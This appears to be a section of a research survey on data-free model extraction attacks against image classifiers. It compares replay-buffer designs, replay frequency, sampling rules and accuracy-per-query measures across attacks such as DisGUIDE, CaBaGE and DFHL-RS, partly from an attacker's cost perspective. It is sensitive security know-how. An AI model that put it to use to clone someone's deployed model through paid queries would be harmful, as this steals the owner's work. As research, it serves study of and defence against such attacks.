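Larger buffers replay older samples on average. In a full buffer of one million, the average sample is 500,000 queries old, compared with 25,000 in a full buffer of 50,000.

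The result is different when the buffer never fills, as in MAZE or in any attack with fewer queries than places. At round k, the buffer contains kB samples, so each one comes up b/k times on average. A sample stored at round t of T rounds then has

expected replays = b × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/T) ≈ b · ln(T/t).

With 250,000 queries, batches of 250 and b = 12, there are 1,000 rounds:

| Round in which the sample enters the buffer | Expected replays |
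|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 500 | 8 |
| 900 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | Almost none |

Each sample is still replayed 12 times on average, because the attacker draws 12 stored samples for every new one. But the first tenth of the images gets about a third of all the replays, and the last tenth gets about 0.5%. This is a poor use of training time, because the earliest images come from a generator that has barely started to learn, while the latest ones reflect the mistakes the clone still makes.

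The same imbalance occurs on a smaller scale while a circular buffer fills. In the example with 8 million queries, an image from around the 10,000th query gets about 14 replays, while images from the last million queries get 1.5 on average.

An attacker could correct much of this by continuing to train on the stored samples after the last query. MAZE and DisGUIDE both stop training when the query budget runs out, although continuing would take only computing time. The extra training would be ordinary training on a fixed set, which uses each stored answer equally often.

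### The effect of buffer size and replay frequency

Rosenthal and colleagues tested both settings of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, with soft labels and 8 million queries. For buffer size, they report final accuracy averaged over four runs. The last column gives the average age of a sample in a full buffer.

| Buffer size | Clone accuracy | Average age, in queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 93.06% | 25,000 |
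| 100,000 | 93.00% | 50,000 |
| 250,000 | 93.30% | 125,000 |
| 500,000 | 93.26% | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 93.36% | 500,000 |

A buffer 20 times as large raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a small buffer is sufficient and that a large one may be slightly better. The calculation above helps explain the small gain, since buffer size changed only the age of the replayed samples, not how many the clones trained on.

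The sweep is therefore an indirect test of forgetting. If the clones were losing much of what they had learned several hundred thousand queries earlier, the largest buffer should have performed clearly better than the others. The sweep does not rule out faster forgetting, because even the smallest buffer covers the last 195 rounds and would protect against it. It also does not show what happens with hard labels, the setting in which *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* reports large swings in accuracy.

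Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) found that its replay method, CLEAR, was just as effective when memory was severely limited.

Replay frequency had a larger effect:

| b | Clone accuracy | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 7.0 hours |
| 2 | 93.0% | 9.1 hours |
| 3 | 93.4% | 11.2 hours |
| 4 | 93.6% | 13.1 hours |
| 5 | 93.7% | 15.2 hours |

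Each additional batch adds about two hours to the run time and improves accuracy less than the one before. If this run-time trend also holds below b = 1, the attack would take about five hours without replay, and replay would account for more than half the run time at b = 3.

Rosenthal and colleagues chose b = 3 as the best compromise between accuracy and run time, but an attacker who pays for queries would probably choose a higher value. Raising b from 3 to 5 added 0.38 percentage points of accuracy and took four more hours of computing. Raising the query budget from 8 million to 20 million at b = 3 added 0.66 points, from 93.36% to 94.02%. At BigML's 2016 prices, those 12 million extra queries would have cost between $1,200 and $60,000. The four extra hours, on a graphics card a few years old, would cost very little and gave over half as much improvement. Both gains are small because the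 victim model's own accuracy of 95.54% leaves little room for improvement.

### Replay compared with no replay

DisGUIDE's sweep starts at b = 1, so it does not measure the gain from having a buffer. Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE with and without its replay phase and found that replay improved clone accuracy by 7.3% on average. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, or how many queries the two versions used.

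They credit replay with reducing forgetting and with keeping the generator from returning to images like those it has already produced.

However, removing the replay phase also removes ten of the clone's 15 training steps per round, so the version without replay trained its clone a third as much for the same number of queries. Some of the 7.3% could come from this extra training rather than from reduced forgetting. A fairer control would train the clone three times on each new batch and store nothing. If replay still did better by a similar margin, the age and variety of the stored samples would be the likely reason.

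In the distillation experiments by Binici and colleagues, where answers are free, replay added about one point at best. Distillation and model extraction are too different to compare directly, but replay should be worth more when each new answer costs money.

Replay has a far larger effect in continual learning. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) trained a classifier on the CIFAR-10 classes one group at a time. Without stored samples, the model forgot almost everything except the latest group and finished at 19.26% accuracy. With 200 stored samples, an existing method called DER++ reached 64.88%, and the paper's own method reached 69.04%. These numbers are a poor guide to extraction because old classes disappear from the new training data in that test, while the class-diversity loss in DisGUIDE pushes the generator to include every class in every batch.

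### Three or twelve replayed batches

The best evidence on replay with small query budgets comes from the CaBaGE paper, although its main purpose was to test other changes. Rosenthal and colleagues first ran DisGUIDE with its default b = 3, then reran it with b = 12 for a fairer comparison with CaBaGE. They report no other change between the runs. The table shows nine of the 17 pairs, with 95% confidence intervals. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a plain fully connected network, and AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet are image classifier designs.

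| Data set | Victim | Queries | DisGUIDE, b = 3 | DisGUIDE, b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | MLP | 25,000 | 11.35 ± 0.00% | 11.35 ± 0.00% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | AlexNet | 25,000 | 18.11 ± 5.23% | 74.10 ± 2.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AlexNet | 100,000 | 54.47 ± 5.29% | 74.66 ± 2.09% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | AlexNet | 100,000 | 19.39 ± 6.70% | 64.01 ± 2.40% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | VGG-16 | 100,000 | 79.96 ± 3.21% | 88.37 ± 0.87% |
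| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | 100,000 | 75.83 ± 0.77% | 76.05 ± 1.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 18.05 ± 5.97% | 22.04 ± 2.64% |
| ImageNet subset | AlexNet | 250,000 | 18.92 ± 0.91% | 43.11 ± 3.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 2,000,000 | 32.65 ± 0.64% | 34.71 ± 1.28% |

Accuracy was higher at b = 12 than at b = 3 in 16 of the 17 pairs and the same in the other. The median gain was 4 points, but the four largest gains, all with AlexNet, ranged from 20 to 56 points. Some of the small gains may be due to chance. The b = 3 results are averages of three runs, while most of the b = 12 results are averages of nine. CaBaGE appears in both sets of experiments with the same settings, and its averages differ by up to 2.2 points. Seven of the 17 pairs differ by less than that.

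The very large gains probably come mostly from extra training steps rather than from reduced forgetting. An attack with 100,000 queries in batches of 250 has only 400 rounds. At b = 3, the clone takes 1,600 training steps, compared with about 125,000 in the CIFAR-10 attack with 8 million queries. With so few steps, the AlexNet clone scores 19.39% on house numbers, about what it would get by always answering with the most common digit, so it has hardly begun to learn. At b = 12, it takes 5,200 steps and reaches 64.01%. The shortage of steps would also explain why replay frequency matters so much here and so little in the larger attack, where the clones have more than enough steps at any b.

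The MLP on handwritten digits is an exception. Every run ended at 11.35% accuracy, which is the share of ones in the test images, and this suggests that the clones labelled every image as a one. If nearly all the stored answers are the same, the clone cannot learn about the other nine digits from further training on them.

CaBaGE's lead over DisGUIDE shrank or reversed when both attacks used the same replay frequency, b. On house numbers with AlexNet, CaBaGE led by 57 points at DisGUIDE's default setting, but by only about 10 when both used b = 12. With VGG-16, CaBaGE led by 4 points at DisGUIDE's default setting and trailed by 4 when the replay frequencies matched. The comparison at larger budgets still sets DisGUIDE's published results at b = 3 against CaBaGE at b = 12, so CaBaGE's 6.5-point lead on CIFAR-100 with soft labels may come partly from a setting that DisGUIDE could adopt without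 additional queries.

### When more replay lowers accuracy

In a separate experiment, Rosenthal and colleagues varied the number of replayed batches for two victim models. They ran the same attack with DisGUIDE's buffer and with CaBaGE's, which balances the classes and favours difficult samples. For an MLP trained on handwritten digits, replaying more batches kept raising the extracted model's accuracy with CaBaGE's buffer, but with DisGUIDE's buffer accuracy rose and then fell. For VGG-16 trained on house numbers, more replay lowered accuracy with both buffers.

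The VGG-16 result seems to conflict with the table above, where the same attack on the same kind of victim gained 8.4 points between b = 3 and b = 12. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gain, because the confidence intervals of the two figures do not overlap. The MLP result is also hard to reconcile with the table, where DisGUIDE had the same 11.35% at both frequencies. Rosenthal and colleagues do not discuss either discrepancy, and they do not give the query budget or learning rate for this experiment. A difference in either setting could explain the discrepancies. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same experiment as evidence that more replay can raise accuracy with diminishing returns, but they do not mention the decline on house numbers there. The experiment shows that more replay can lower accuracy, but someone would need to repeat it with all the settings stated to establish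 where the decline begins.

Rosenthal and colleagues do not explain the decline. One possible cause is overfitting, in which the clone memorises the stored answers without learning how the victim behaves on other images. The average number of repetitions does not look excessive. At b = 12, the clone trains on each image 13 times on average, counting its first use, whereas Kariyappa and colleagues trained their Knockoff Nets clones for 100 epochs on a fixed set of public images. But with an unfilled buffer, the clone trains on some images far more often than others. In an attack with 400 rounds, it trains on the first batch about 80 times. In the first round, it goes through the same 250 images 13 times in a row because the buffer contains nothing else.

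Hard labels could make this worse. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match the victim's, so repeated training stops changing the clone's predictions once they match. With hard labels, repeated training makes the clone more and more certain, even about an image for which the victim was almost undecided between two classes. DisGUIDE's sweep up to b = 5 showed no decline, but it used soft labels and 8 million different images, so it does not rule out overfitting in smaller attacks with hard labels.

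The learning rate is another possible cause. Every replayed batch updates the clone's weights, so a rate that works well at b = 3 may be too high at b = 12. In an attack that uses two clones, both train on the same replayed samples. If heavy repetition makes them more alike, their disagreement will be less useful for training the generator.

An attacker can check for overfitting by holding out a small share of the answered images from training. For example, holding out 2% of a 100,000-query budget gives 2,000 test images. If the clones' loss keeps falling on the replayed images but rises on the held-out ones, b is probably too high. The attacker could also measure the loss on each new batch before training on it, which would leave every answer available for training. But the generator is designed to produce images on which the clones disagree, so this loss may stay high even when the clones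 are improving.

Neither test shows how the clone performs on real photographs. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker without data cannot easily tune an attack's settings. They kept b at 12 in all their CaBaGE experiments, although their results suggest that the best value depends on the victim and the data set.

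## Choosing which samples to keep and replay

A replay buffer needs a rule for what to discard when it is full and a rule for which stored samples to draw for training. DisGUIDE overwrites the oldest sample and draws at random. An attacker can change both rules without making more queries.

The attack replays an answer b times on average, where b is the replay frequency, whatever rules it uses to keep and replay samples. The rules determine how evenly it spreads these replays and whether they go to recent, rare or difficult samples.

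### Oldest first, random replacement and reservoir sampling

Discarding the oldest sample leaves only recent queries in the buffer. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names this as a cause of forgetting in programs that learn several tasks in sequence, because the buffer loses samples from earlier tasks.

Random replacement keeps some older samples. In the distillation method of Binici and colleagues, each new batch replaces a randomly chosen one once the memory bank is full. They tested a bank of ten batches on handwritten digits. Accuracy rose more steadily when they added a batch every five epochs, but the best results came from adding one every epoch. A batch stays in the bank for ten additions on average, which is about 50 epochs on the five-epoch schedule and 10 on the one-epoch schedule.

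Reservoir sampling, which Vitter published in 1985, gives every sample seen so far in a stream the same chance of being in the buffer. The first s samples fill the buffer's s places. For each later sample, the Nth in the stream, the program picks a random whole number from 1 to N. If the number is s or lower, the new sample replaces the sample in that place. Otherwise, the program discards the new one. After this step, each of the N samples has probability s/N of being in the buffer.

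This works well in continual learning. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* tested it on 900 million frames of experience, with buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames. All three performed well, although the smallest was slightly more prone to forgetting.

Reservoir sampling suits an attacker less well, because many of the answers the attacker paid for never enter the buffer. With a buffer of s samples and N queries, the expected number of answers that enter is s × (1 + ln(N/s)), which is 3.1 million for a buffer of one million and 8 million queries. The clone trains on the other 4.9 million answers only once. The table compares the three rules for this attack with b = 3.

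| Rule | Answers that enter the buffer | Average age of stored samples at the end | Answers never replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | All | 500,000 queries | About 5% |
| Random replacement | All | About 1 million queries | About 25% |
| Reservoir sampling | 38% | 4 million queries | At least 62% |

The figures of 5% and 25% apply to samples that enter a full buffer and stay until another sample replaces them. Random replacement has the higher figure, 25% or 1/(1 + b), because it removes some samples soon after they arrive. In DisGUIDE's test, a buffer 20 times as large improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, so keeping older samples in a reservoir probably doesn't justify leaving most answers unreplayed.

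A buffer can also combine old and recent samples. *The Recycler* (2026), a system for training models on data from running simulations, divides its buffer into a recent part and a long-term part. New samples enter the recent part. When it overflows, its most frequently drawn samples move to the long-term part, which discards samples at random when full. Each training batch takes a fixed share from each part. This could suit extraction because samples that the clone has rarely replayed stay in the recent part. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* includes a variant that changes only how samples are drawn. Half of each batch is drawn uniformly from the whole buffer, and the other half favours recent experience.

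*Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2025) modifies a continual learning method that stores a model's past outputs and trains the model to keep producing them. Kobayashi notes that this hinders learning when the past outputs are wrong. An attacker extracting a model does not have this problem, because the stored outputs come from the victim.

### Class balance and difficulty in continual learning

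Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Experience Replay*, made two changes to reservoir sampling. The first deals with classes that random selection can leave out. If a stream contains C equally common classes, the probability that a given class is missing from s random samples is

(1 − 1/C)^s.

If each place in a buffer is equally likely to hold any of ten classes, the chance that a given class is missing is 35% with ten places. With 200 places it is less than one in a billion, so an attacker with a buffer of a million samples has little reason to worry about it. The bigger problem for the attacker is that the victim may return some labels far more often than others.

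Balanced reservoir sampling admits new samples with the same probability as ordinary reservoir sampling, but each one replaces a random sample from the class with the most samples in the buffer. Buzzega and colleagues tested this on 1,020 items from six classes with a buffer of 12, where the ideal is two items per class. The mean squared error from that ideal was 0.28, compared with 1.64 for ordinary reservoir sampling.

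The other change makes the buffer more likely to discard samples that the model has already learned, as indicated by a low training loss. The program stores each sample's most recent loss and updates it only when drawing that sample for replay, which avoids running the model on the whole buffer.

Buzzega and colleagues tried both changes on CIFAR-10, with the classes arriving two at a time and a buffer of 200 images. Class balance raised accuracy from 51.02% to 52.75%, and adding the loss rule raised it to 59.18%. On CIFAR-100, the two changes together added one point. On CIFAR-10, both gains were smaller than the gain from randomly altering each image every time it is replayed, which had raised accuracy from 24.06% to 44.78%. An attacker can do the same with stored images, as Zhu and colleagues did with random crops, but altering a generated image may change the label the victim would give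 it.

*AdaER* (2023) also combines the two ideas. It balances the number of samples per class and removes the least important samples, using a score from the part of its algorithm that selects samples for replay.

These buffers are much smaller than those used in extraction. Buzzega and colleagues calculate that a 500-sample buffer replays an early CIFAR-10 sample about 5,000 times, whereas CaBaGE replays each answer 12 times on average. The loss rule is meant to reduce overfitting to a small buffer, so it may help much less in an attack whose buffer holds a million samples.

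### One memory bank for each class

CaBaGE adapts these ideas to extraction. Its "class-balanced difficulty-weighted replay" works as follows:

1. When the victim returns a label for the first time, the attacker creates a memory bank for that class.
2. Each queried image goes into the bank for the label that the victim gave it.
3. The capacity of each bank is the total buffer size divided by the number of classes found so far. With a million places and ten classes, each bank can hold 100,000 samples.
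4. Each replayed batch contains the same number of samples from every bank, which is 25 in a batch of 250 with ten classes.
5. When a bank is full, each new sample replaces a stored one, and samples with a low recent loss are more likely to go.

Drawing equally from each class can change the clone's training considerably. Suppose the victim labels 22,500 of 25,000 generated images as the digit 1, and the remaining 2,500 are spread evenly over the other nine digits. A random batch of 250 contains about 225 ones and three of each other digit, while a batch drawn under CaBaGE's rule contains 25 of each digit. If the attacker finds all ten classes early and b is 12, the attacker replays each image of a 1 about 1.3 times and each of the others about 108 times. The clone therefore has a better chance of learning the rare classes, but also a higher risk of memorising their few images.

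For step 5, Rosenthal and colleagues calculate a replacement weight whenever a batch of samples gets new loss values:

weight = largest loss in the batch − the sample's own loss.

Suppose a bank contains only four samples, all from the same batch. With hard labels, each sample's loss is −ln of the probability in the second column.

| Loss | Clone's probability for the victim's label | Weight | Chance of replacement |
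|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |

The weights add up to 4.8, so the easiest sample has a chance of 2.1/4.8, or 44%. The subtraction also fixes a problem in the formula that Buzzega and colleagues printed, which scales the negative loss to match the class counts and adds the two. These scores always sum to zero, so they cannot be turned into probabilities.

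With CaBaGE's weights, one sample with an extreme loss can make the choice among the others nearly uniform. If a fifth sample with a loss of 10 joins the batch, the other four have chances between 22% and 28%. Weights from different batches are also hard to compare. A sample with a loss of 0.5 has a weight of 0.1 if the largest loss in its batch is 0.6, and a weight of 2.5 if the largest is 3.

The stored losses can also be out of date. The attack draws 3,000 samples per round from a buffer of up to a million, so when the buffer is full, each sample is drawn about once every 333 rounds on average. The clone takes about 4,300 training steps between draws, and may have learned the sample from similar ones or forgotten it.

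### Comparison with DisGUIDE's buffer

Rosenthal and colleagues measured the effect of the new buffer by comparing DisGUIDE with and without it. They set b = 12 in both versions and ran each experiment nine times. The victim models returned hard labels.

| Data set | Victim | Queries | DisGUIDE's buffer | CaBaGE's buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP | 25,000 | 11.35 ± 0.00% | 48.58 ± 5.73% |
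| MNIST | LeNet | 25,000 | 94.20 ± 0.55% | 94.02 ± 0.88% |
| MNIST | AlexNet | 25,000 | 74.10 ± 2.11% | 71.64 ± 4.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | 100,000 | 42.28 ± 4.40% | 72.80 ± 2.85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 100,000 | 69.12 ± 1.12% | 67.10 ± 1.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AlexNet | 100,000 | 74.66 ± 2.09% | 75.76 ± 2.19% |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 100,000 | 88.37 ± 0.87% | 86.67 ± 2.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 100,000 | 76.05 ± 1.81% | 77.87 ± 1.52% |
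| SVHN | AlexNet | 100,000 | 64.01 ± 2.40% | 72.27 ± 2.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 250,000 | 26.25 ± 3.45% | 30.09 ± 1.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 22.04 ± 2.64% | 28.78 ± 4.10% |
| ImageNet subset | AlexNet | 250,000 | 43.11 ± 3.17% | 46.67 ± 2.07% |
| ImageNet subset | VGG-16 | 250,000 | 38.94 ± 5.39% | 27.13 ± 4.37% |

Average accuracy rose in eight settings and fell in five, with a median change of 1.8 points. Rosenthal and colleagues report four statistically significant gains and one significant loss, for VGG-16 on the ImageNet subset.

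The two largest gains, 37 and 31 points, were for MLPs. With DisGUIDE's buffer, the MLP clones on MNIST apparently labelled every image as a 1. Drawing equally from each label should help here, if the victim has returned at least a few other labels. Where DisGUIDE already worked well, the new buffer made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

These results provide almost no evidence about the difficulty weights, which matter only when a bank is full. With ten classes, each bank can hold 100,000 samples, so in the nine settings with at most 100,000 queries, the attack never had to discard anything once it had found all ten classes. With 250,000 queries, a bank would overflow only if the victim gave one label to more than 40% of the images on CIFAR-10, or to more than a third on the 12-class ImageNet subset. DisGUIDE's circular buffer of one million samples did not overwrite anything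 at these budgets either. The gains must therefore come from balanced drawing, at least in nearly all of these settings.

Balanced drawing may also explain the loss on the ImageNet subset. If the victim rarely returned some of the 12 labels, the clone would have replayed the few images with those labels very often. When Rosenthal and colleagues added the generator ensemble, accuracy recovered to 39.57%, perhaps because the ensemble produced more varied images for the rare classes. However, that figure has a confidence interval of ±8.13 points, and they do not report how often the victim returned each label.

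The difficulty weights did come into play in four further settings with 2 million queries, where the buffer had to discard about half the samples. Rosenthal and colleagues ran these only three times each:

| Data set | Victim | DisGUIDE's buffer | CaBaGE's buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 25.22 ± 1.98% | 25.74 ± 2.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 34.71 ± 1.28% | 38.99 ± 1.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 13.70 ± 0.97% | 12.15 ± 0.60% |
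| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 9.68 ± 1.19% | 9.98 ± 0.73% |

They conclude that the two buffers perform similarly here. Three of the four results fit this conclusion, but the 4.3-point gain for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 is too large to dismiss. The experiment changes the draws and the replacement rule together, so it cannot show which caused the gain. A better test would use a small buffer, with room for say 50,000 samples, and compare class banks that discard at random with class banks that use the difficulty weights.

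Newer extraction work does not seem to include such a test. MetaDFME, the attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, keeps DisGUIDE's buffer and changes the generator. This raised final accuracy on MNIST from 79.96% to 90.26%, so improving the queries can help more than improving the buffer. DualCOS, an attack by Yang and Chen, uses two clones and includes modules for "optimal sample selection" and "sample potential mining". Wang and Luan say it uses active sampling and disagreement to reuse its samples as much as possible.

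### When difficulty is a good guide

A high loss means the clone gives a low probability to the victim's label. If the image lies near the victim's boundary between cats and dogs, the label shows which side it is on, and further training can move the clone's boundary closer to the victim's. In 2025, Pei, Lyu and colleagues made a related argument about new queries in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing*. They say that many existing methods generate images that the clone already classifies with confidence, and that this makes the victim's behaviour difficult to copy.

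However, a generated image can also be difficult because it resembles nothing the victim was trained on. The victim still has to return a label, but that label may depend on chance details of its training. Jagielski and colleagues' clones, for example, matched their victim on only about 60% of random-noise images. Learning such labels does little for accuracy on real photographs. If the clone can't learn them, the loss on those images stays high and CaBaGE's rule keeps the images in the buffer, where they take up more and more space. Buzzega and colleagues had less reason to worry about this because they replayed real, correctly labelled pictures.

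Hard labels can also make the rule overrate a sample's difficulty. Suppose the victim gives an image probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", but returns only "cat". A clone with exactly the same probabilities has a loss of −ln 0.51 = 0.67. On an image where both models give "cat" 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The rule therefore treats the first image as much harder, although the clone already matches the victim on both. With soft labels, CaBaGE compares the clone's logits with the victim's, so the loss is zero in both cases.

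An attacker with two clones could rank stored samples by how much the clones disagree. Rosenthal and colleagues use disagreement to train DisGUIDE's generator because the attacker doesn't know the victim's answer before a query. For samples in the buffer, the attacker already knows the answer, so the loss is usually a better measure. It also reveals mistakes that both clones share. Disagreement helps with the 0.51 example, however, because two clones that both match the victim will agree.

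The change in a sample's loss may be more useful than its current level when choosing what to replay. If the loss is still at 2 after 20 replays, more replays probably won't help, but if it is falling, they probably will. Tracking the change requires storing one or two extra numbers per sample. The buffer should also keep some easy samples to protect against forgetting.

### High-entropy examples in DFHL-RS

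Difficulty can also guide how an attacker alters stored images before querying them again. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called DFHL-RS that does this. The victim models had gone through adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with small changes to its inputs. The attack aims to produce a clone that copies both this robustness and the victim's accuracy.

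In each of 300 epochs, the attack generates one batch of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and adds it to a memory bank that never discards anything. It then trains the clone for 500 steps. In each step, it:

1. draws 256 images at random from the bank and alters them by cropping, flipping, rotating and adding noise;
2. moves each image towards higher entropy in ten small steps;
3. queries the victim with the new images;
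4. trains the clone on the hard labels.

The second step repeats the update

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓ H(clone(x))),

where H is the entropy of the clone's prediction and α is 0.03. This makes the clone less certain about the image and usually moves it closer to one of the clone's decision boundaries.

The bank in DFHL-RS stores images without answers, and every draw produces a new image that needs a new query. DFHL-RS therefore reuses inputs but trains the clone on each answer only once. It makes 300 × 500 × 256 = 38.4 million queries in total, based on only 76,800 stored images.

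As in other buffers that never fill up, the attack mostly reuses early images. It draws an image from the first epoch about 3,100 times on average, and one from the last epoch fewer than twice. Yuan and colleagues say that the bank prevents catastrophic forgetting, but they do not test the attack without the bank.

An earlier method, uncertain examples, moves images towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this gathers them where all the classes meet, while high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries. The formulas in the paper do not quite support this distinction. With K classes, the divergence they print for uncertain examples is

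KL(p ‖ uniform) = ln K − H(p),

so minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. The reverse divergence, KL(uniform ‖ p), strongly penalises any class with a probability close to zero and would fit their description better, so the experiments may have used that version.

The results also suggest that the objective matters less than limiting how far each image can move. In a test with real CIFAR-100 images as queries, a clone trained on high-entropy examples had 18.98% accuracy on adversarial images. Using the objective for uncertain examples lowered this to 18.26%, while limiting how far each image could move lowered it to 15.90%.

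In the full data-free attack on CIFAR-10, the victim had 82.57% accuracy on ordinary test images and 47.91% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong adversarial attacks. The clone reached 77.86% and 39.51%, compared with 74.24% and 34.41% when the same attack used uncertain examples.

Yuan and colleagues also halved the query budget in three ways:

| Change | Queries | Training steps | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
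|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 million | 150,000 | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Half the batch size | 19.2 million | 150,000 | 75.79% | 36.42% |
| Half the steps per epoch | 19.2 million | 75,000 | 74.07% | 35.19% |
| Half the epochs | 19.2 million | 75,000 | 73.81% | 34.73% |

The version that kept all 150,000 training steps lost about two points of ordinary accuracy, and the other two lost about four. So some of the loss from a smaller budget probably comes from training the clone less. An attacker could make up for the missing training without more queries by storing the high-entropy images with their labels and replaying them.

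## Measuring clone accuracy per query

An efficient extraction attack produces a good clone from few queries, and researchers combine these two quantities in several ways. Let A(q) be the clone's accuracy on real test images after q queries, and Q the query budget. Then

accuracy at a fixed budget = A(Q)

relative accuracy = A(Q) / victim's accuracy

queries to reach a target a = the smallest q for which A(q) ≥ a

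average accuracy = the mean of A(q) over all q from 0 to Q.

The average summarises the whole accuracy curve, so an attack also scores higher if its clone becomes accurate early. Fidelity, the share of test images on which the clone gives the same answer as the victim, can replace accuracy in any of these formulas.

Rosenthal and colleagues, for example, compared DisGUIDE and CaBaGE on CIFAR-100 using soft labels, 10 million queries and a victim model with 77.52% accuracy.

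| Measure | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 10 million queries | 69.47% | 75.96% |
| Relative accuracy | 69.47 / 77.52 = 0.90 | 75.96 / 77.52 = 0.98 |
| Fidelity after 10 million queries | 77.64% | 89.56% |
| Queries to reach 69.47% accuracy | 10 million | 2.43 million |

CaBaGE is ahead on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on whether the comparison is of accuracy (6.5 points higher), fidelity (12 points higher) or queries used (76% fewer).

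The accuracy and fidelity figures also imply that CaBaGE's clone copied at least 60% of the victim's mistakes. The clone is right on 75.96% of the images, so both models can be right on at most 75.96%. They agree on 89.56%, so they make the same mistake on at least 13.6% of the images, which is about 60% of the 22.48% that the victim gets wrong. The copied mistakes are useful to an attacker doing reconnaissance, but not to a thief.

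### Rankings that depend on the measure

Relative accuracy allows comparisons between victims of different quality, and it can reverse a ranking. With 100,000 queries, CaBaGE's clone of a ResNet-18 house-number classifier had 78.09% accuracy, and its clone of an AlexNet classifier had 76.04%. The victims' own accuracies were 95.28% and 89.82%, so the relative accuracies are 0.82 and 0.85. The AlexNet clone came closer to matching its victim, although the ResNet-18 clone is more useful to a thief because it is more accurate.

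Which of two attacks is more accurate can also depend on the query budget. In Thesia and Suthar's experiments on house numbers, DiMEx led DFME by 16.5 points after 2,000 queries but trailed it by 1.7 points after 100,000.

Final accuracy and the full accuracy curve can also rank methods differently. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, MetaDFME with one generator adaptation step per round finished slightly below DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10. But Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac found little difference between MetaDFME's accuracy curves with one, two and five steps, and the two-step version led DisGUIDE by about 15 points in the second quarter of the attack. An attacker with 2.5 million queries would therefore probably have reason to prefer the one-step version over DisGUIDE, but an attacker with 10 million would not.

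Averaging their figures for the four quarters of the budget gives the average accuracy over the attack:

| Data set | DisGUIDE, average | MetaDFME, average | MetaDFME's lead on average | MetaDFME's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 86.0% | 89.0% | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 73.8% | 9.4 points | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 12.8 points | 6.2 points |

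Average accuracy matters to an attacker who may lose access at any moment, while final accuracy matters to one who expects to use the whole query budget.

Stability is a poor measure by itself because a clone that learns very slowly also changes very little. In the third quarter on CIFAR-100, DFME had the narrowest confidence interval of the three attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, at ±0.16 points, but its accuracy averaged 22%.

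### Published results

The table below lists results for five data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with ResNet-18 clones. "Rerun" marks results that Nguyen and colleagues obtained for other groups' attacks.

| Data set and labels | Attack | Queries | Victim | Clone accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | DFME | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
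| | DFME, rerun | 30 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | 59.09% | 0.62 |
| | DFMS | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.59% | 91.24% | 0.95 |
| | DisGUIDE | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 94.02% | 0.98 |
| | CaBaGE | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 94.36% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, hard | DFMS | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.59% | 84.51% | 0.88 |
| | DisGUIDE | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 87.93% | 0.92 |
| | CaBaGE | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 89.28% | 0.93 |
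| | DisGUIDE, rerun | 10 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | 81.82% | 0.86 |
| | MetaDFME | 10 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | 85.24% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, soft | DFME, rerun | 30 million | ResNet-18, 77.28% | 24.26% | 0.31 |
| | DisGUIDE | 10 million | ResNet-34, 77.52% | 69.47% | 0.90 |
| | CaBaGE | 10 million | ResNet-34, 77.52% | 75.96% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, hard | DFMS | 10 million | ResNet-18, 78.52% | 43.56% | 0.55 |
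| | DisGUIDE | 10 million | ResNet-18, 77.70% | 62.04% | 0.80 |
| | DisGUIDE | 10 million | ResNet-34, 77.52% | 58.72% | 0.76 |
| | CaBaGE | 10 million | ResNet-34, 77.52% | 64.45% | 0.83 |
| | DisGUIDE, rerun | 10 million | ResNet-18, 77.28% | 50.21% | 0.65 |
| | MetaDFME | 10 million | ResNet-18, 77.28% | 56.42% | 0.73 |

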